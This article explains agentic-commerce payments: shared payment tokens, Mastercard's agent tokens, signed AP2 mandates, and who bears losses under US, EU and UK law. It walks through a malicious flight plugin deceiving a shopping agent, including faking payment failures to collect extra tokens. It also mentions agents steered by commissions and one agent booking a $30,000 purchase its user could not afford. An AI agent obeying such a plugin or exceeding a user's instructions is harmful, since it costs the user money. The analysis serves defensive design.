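On 22 September 2026, ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*. The risks it lists include agents that ask customers for their card details and enter them directly into websites, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn*. The banks also worry that agents will steer people towards payment methods with weaker protection.

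InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026) reports six banks' concern that higher commissions or lower computing costs for an agent's provider could influence which products and payment methods the agent favours. A commission could sway the agent's choice as much as a plugin's description does, even if the seller deceives no one.

The banks expect more disputes too. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reports that they complain of "unclear and inefficient allocation of liability" and of procedures that leave out some of the companies involved. A chargeback, for instance, involves the cardholder's bank and the seller's bank but not the company that runs the agent, even if that company's model chose the seller.

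The banks propose that liability should depend on where in the transaction a risk or error arises. They also want auditable records of the customer's instructions, identity and intent. These principles are voluntary and have no timetable. The Paypers' *Six global banks publish agentic commerce principles* says a further paper will explain how to apply them.

The banks have an interest in the outcome because stablecoins and other new methods may displace the cards they issue, and because customers will come to them first when a purchase goes wrong. But their complaint about typed card details is well founded, since the research on web agents independently found the same weakness.

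### A shared payment token, step by step

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published one alternative to typed card details in September 2025, as part of their Agentic Commerce Protocol. Stripe calls it a shared payment token. If the traveller bought her ticket this way, the payment would take five steps:

1. The seller's server sends the agent's application the details of the purchase, including the final price.
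2. The application shows them to the traveller, who chooses a card and confirms.
3. The application sends the card details to the seller's payment processor, the company that handles card payments for the seller, together with an "allowance" that limits their use.
4. The processor stores the card and returns a token, which the application passes to the seller.
5. The seller asks the processor to charge the token. The processor checks the request against the allowance and charges the card only if it complies.

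For a ticket costing €180, the allowance might look like this, with the amount in cents:

```json
{
  "reason": "one_time",
  "max_amount": 18000,
  "currency": "eur",
  "merchant_id": "cheapfares",
  "checkout_session_id": "booking_71",
  "expires_at": "2027-05-01T12:00:00Z"
}
```

With a payment token, the language model never has to read or write the card number. The seller never receives it either, which makes a token safer than a credential broker that sends the plugin the real number.

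OpenAI first used the protocol for Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT. It later began sending buyers to third-party apps rather than handling purchases itself, according to Trusted Agents' newsletter *The Agentic Shift*. The seller's app then determines how the traveller pays, so she can't assume a purchase that begins in ChatGPT will use a limited token. The arrangement may change again, because Visa formed a partnership with OpenAI in June 2026. Richard Crone, a payments consultant, complained in American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* that Visa was equipping the AI companies before its own banks and retailers.

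### Mastercard's token for ordinary checkout pages

Shared payment tokens require sellers to support a new protocol. For its Agent Pay programme, Mastercard has instead designed a token that fits the card fields of existing checkout forms. An agent verified by Mastercard enters the token in place of the card number. A small airline could therefore accept payments from agents without rewriting its website.

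Mastercard, working with ING and the payment processor Worldline, has carried out a live payment made by an AI agent. According to Mastercard, the consumer approves the final purchase and the transaction is labelled as made by an agent. The bank then authenticates the customer and decides whether to authorise the payment. If the agent typed in a card number instead, the bank would not know that an agent was involved, because the payment would look much like any other online purchase.

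All banks in Europe that issue Mastercard cards can now take part at network level, according to Mastercard's *Europe is building the foundations for trusted agentic commerce*. The live transactions it describes were controlled, and customers confirmed them with passkeys, login keys stored on a device that the owner unlocks, for example with a fingerprint.

With this kind of verification, the seller knows which agents to trust. Visa's *Security and Trust* says merchants have to distinguish malicious bots from agents acting for a customer, because blocking a genuine agent loses a sale. *Banks need to be at the table*, an opinion piece in American Banker, argues that the industry is building payment methods for agents faster than it is building ways to identify them. It compares this to the early years of online shopping, when card fraud cost the industry billions before better checks arrived.

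### Signed purchase mandates

A token can show that a payment stayed within a limit, but not what the customer asked for. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to address this. Existing payment systems are designed for a person dealing directly with a seller's website or a payment app. AP2 is meant to prove that the user authorized an agent to make a particular purchase and that the agent's request reflects what the user wanted.

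The proof consists of mandates, which are digitally signed documents. A private key on the user's device produces the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If someone changes the price or the seller afterwards, the check fails.

The first version of AP2 distinguished purchases that the user approves on the spot from those the agent makes while she is absent. When she is present, the seller prepares and signs a "cart" that lists the product and price. Her device displays this cart and signs it when she approves. The card network and her bank receive a separate payment mandate, which records that an agent took part and whether she was present.

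If a user won't be present for a purchase, she signs an intent mandate in advance. For example, the mandate could allow the agent to buy one ticket from Lisbon to Oslo for at most €200 before Friday. The agent can buy as soon as it finds a match, but a seller that is unsure what she wants can require her to come back and confirm.

According to its own description, AP2 is an open extension to other standards, including MCP, and its records should help payment networks decide who is liable. Google and Mastercard have also announced Verifiable Intent, which lets a bank trace an agent's action to the consumer's explicit permission.

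### What a malicious plugin can still do with a token

None of these schemes prevents the traveller's agent from paying a dishonest seller. Suppose the flight plugin's operator has an account with a payment processor, and the agent gives the plugin a token that only this operator can use. The token is limited to €200 and expires after an hour. The table compares it with a card number, again for a ticket advertised at €180.

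| What the operator tries | With the card number | With the token |
|---|---|---|
| Take €180 and send no ticket | Possible | Possible |
| Charge €200 instead of €180 | Possible | Possible |
| Charge €900 a week later | Possible until the bank notices or she blocks the card | Blocked |
| Buy something at another shop | Possible if the shop or bank makes no further check | Blocked |
| Keep her name, passport number and route | Possible | Possible |
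| Claim that the payment failed and ask for a card number | Unnecessary | Possible |

A cap equal to the exact price would stop the €20 overcharge. Such a cap is easy to set if the traveller approves a finished cart, but an agent that buys while she is away needs some room for fares to change.

A limit on each token does not limit the total either. If the agent issues *n* tokens with a cap of *A* each, the operator can collect up to

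*L* = *n* × *A*

If the plugin claims four times that a payment failed and the agent retries with a new token each time, the agent sends five tokens worth up to €200 each, and the plugin's operator can take up to €1,000. The software that issues tokens therefore needs a spending limit for the whole task, and must count a payment reported as failed towards that limit until the processor confirms that no money moved.

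The token's seller field prevents a thief who steals the token from an honest airline from using it at his own shop, but it gives no protection when the thief is the named seller. The Green Sheet, a payments industry magazine, similarly argues that most major protocols address whether the seller can trust the buyer's agent much more than whether the buyer can trust the seller. It cites Ask Silver, a scam-detection service, which found fake websites of well-known British retailers among ChatGPT's shopping recommendations.

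PayPal automatically enrolled millions of its existing merchants for purchases through AI services, treating membership of its platform as a sign of legitimacy. A processor usually checks a business before opening an account for it, so a thief has to leave some trace of who he is or steal another company's identity. He needs to do neither to collect card numbers through a web form. But a dishonest company can pass the processor's check, just as it can pass a plugin store's review. An analyst quoted by PaymentsJournal says criminals are already building fraudulent sites with AI agents in mind.

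### US rules on unauthorised payments

If the traveller lives in the United States, her rights depend partly on whether she used a debit or a credit card. For debit cards, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 limits what she can lose through an unauthorised transfer, which is one that someone else starts without actual authority and that brings her no benefit. If her card is lost or stolen, the limit is $50 if she tells her bank within two business days of learning it is gone, and generally $500 if she takes longer. She can lose more if she doesn't report a transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement that shows it.

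The law makes an exception when the consumer has given someone else the card or its details. If she lends a friend her card to buy groceries and he also buys a television, the bank can hold her liable for both purchases unless she had already told the bank that he was no longer allowed to use the card. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that the same exception may apply to agents, in which case consumers would pay for their agents' mistakes.

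It is unclear whether the exception applies, because it refers to a "person" who received the card, and an agent is software. A bank could argue that the traveller gave her card to the company running the agent, which is a legal person. She could respond that the company only supplies software and, like the maker of a web browser, does not receive her card. That comparison is weaker if the company stores the card on its own servers and its model decides whom to pay.

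She could also cite the official commentary on the rules, which treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person who started it got the card from the consumer through fraud. This would cover a plugin operator who tricked her into typing her number. If a malicious plugin tricks her agent instead, a court would have to decide whether that counts as deceiving her.

The Truth in Lending Act limits her liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. Here the bank can also rely on apparent authority, meaning that the cardholder's own conduct made it reasonable to believe the other person had permission. More importantly, she can dispute a charge for goods or services that the seller did not deliver as agreed, even if she authorised the payment. The debit card law has no equivalent right, although the card networks' own rules may help. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed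 Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that the different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase came up at a November 2026 conference of The Clearing House, a US payments company. ConsumerAffairs' *Two banks warn AI shopping bots can be used by scammers* notes that the Federal Trade Commission recommends credit cards for online shopping because of their protections.

At the same conference, an enforcement attorney from New York said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. Regulators have not adopted this position. In January 2026 the Consumer Bankers Association wrote that federal regulators and most state regulators had issued no specific guidance on payments by agents and had not indicated that they would do so soon.

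### Authentication and gross negligence in the EU and UK

European law relies more on checks before the payment. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a bank generally has to verify an online payment with at least two of three things: something the customer knows (such as a PIN), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a fingerprint). For remote payments, the bank also has to link this check to the amount and the recipient, and show the customer both. The UK adopted the same model.

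A customer who approves "€180 to cheapfares.example" in her banking app has seen the amount and the payee, two of the facts that a good confirmation prompt should contain. The instruction "book the cheapest flight" contains neither, so it cannot serve as approval of the payment by itself. Some payments are exempt from this approval step, including many small ones and later charges under an agreement the customer has already approved.

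If a payment is unauthorised, the bank normally has to refund it by the end of the next business day. If someone has misused the customer's card, she may have to bear up to €50 of the loss, or £35 in the UK. She bears the whole loss if she acted fraudulently, or if she deliberately or through gross negligence failed to keep her security details safe. But if the bank did not require the two-part check, she pays nothing unless she acted fraudulently.

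Gross negligence means considerably more than ordinary carelessness. The directive's example is keeping the codes for approving payments next to the card, where others can easily find them. Giving a card number to a widely used shopping agent seems less reckless, since people routinely give their card numbers to shops. If a user told the agent to read bank codes from her text messages and enter them, that would be much riskier for her case, because those codes are meant to prove that she is approving the payment herself.

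Under European law, a customer who authorises a card payment without knowing the exact amount can also ask for a refund within eight weeks if the seller charges more than she could reasonably have expected. This could help if she asked an agent for the "cheapest flight" and it turned out to cost €900. It would not help her recover €180 for a ticket that never arrived, because she could have expected that price.

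UK authorities are still working out how agents fit into these rules. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* describes liability as unresolved. It lists payments by AI agents and changes to customer authentication among the Treasury's active projects in February 2026. The Competition and Markets Authority confirmed in March that existing consumer law applies to AI agents, but this does not establish when a bank may treat an agent's payment as authorised. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, describes the difficulty as meeting payment law's fixed requirements when an AI system may act differently each time.

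### American Express and agent error

A card company can promise more than the law requires. In April 2026 American Express announced a service that "will protect eligible customers from charges related to AI agent error", as CBS News reported. The promise covers purchases made through specified agents, whose identity American Express checks when they pay.

An agent that bought a flight to Osaka when the traveller asked for Oslo would clearly have made an error. A case involving Sebastian Heyneman, who runs a technology company in San Francisco, is less clear. He told an agent made by Tasklet to get him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and it found him one for $30,000, which he could not afford. Tasklet's founder, Andrew Lee, said such problems can arise when a user's instructions conflict. A card company might call this an error by the agent, or a poor instruction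 that the agent carried out correctly.

A payment to a fraudulent plugin may not be an agent error either. If the plugin falsely advertised the lowest fare, the agent did what the traveller asked by booking it. American Express could still treat the charge as fraud or as a purchase the seller never delivered. The promise would be of little use anyway if her agent connected to unknown MCP servers and was not one the company had approved.

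### "Book the cheapest flight"

Suppose the traveller types exactly that, the agent picks the malicious plugin because it advertises a fare of €180, and no ticket arrives. A week later the plugin's operator uses her card number to buy a €900 laptop elsewhere. Her bank has to decide whether she authorised each payment.

She did not authorise the laptop purchase in any ordinary sense, because she asked for a flight and neither she nor her agent started the later payment. The remaining obstacle is the US exception for payments made by someone who received the debit card from its owner. The bank would have to argue that she gave the card to the operator through her agent, and the rule on fraud is a good answer to that.

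The €180 payment is a harder case. Under payment law, authorisation depends mainly on whether the customer agreed to the transfer, and a seller's lie about the product does not usually make the transfer unauthorised. She could argue that she authorised a payment for a flight and that no flight existed. But if she had sent a human assistant to a fake travel agency, the assistant would have paid within the authority she gave. By that comparison, her agent's payment was probably authorised too. The Consumer Bankers Association's white paper similarly describes a consumer's permission to an agent as "prospective and conditional".

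The comparison is imperfect because a human assistant can notice an empty office or a nervous salesman, whereas the agent relied on a description that the thief wrote. The traveller may also never have learned which company would receive her money. In Europe, if her bank did not show her the recipient and the amount, she could argue that she never consented to the payment in the form the bank requires. No court or regulator appears to have decided whether a general instruction to an agent can count as such consent.

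She may not need to win that argument. With a US credit card, she can dispute the €180 because the seller did not deliver the ticket. In the UK, a credit card company shares the seller's liability for many purchases over £100 and up to £30,000, probably including this one. With a debit card, she would depend mainly on the card network's chargeback rules.

It is also unclear who would bear the loss from a bank transfer. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse many customers who were tricked into sending a transfer to a criminal, normally up to £85,000. Those rules were written for cases where the criminal deceived the customer, so they may not apply when the criminal deceived the customer's LLM agent.

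A signed mandate would make the facts clearer, but that wouldn't always help her. If she signed permission to buy a ticket for at most €200 and the agent paid €180, the bank could use the mandate as good evidence that she authorised the payment. If the agent paid €600, she could use it as good evidence that the agent exceeded its instructions, though under the US exception she might still have to pay.

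Without a mandate, the user's bank may see what the agent spent but not what she told it to do. For this reason, ConsumerAffairs advises shoppers to save their instructions, spending limits and approvals. Otherwise the agent's provider may hold the only full record of the conversation, and it has an interest in the outcome of the dispute if she blames its model for choosing the plugin.
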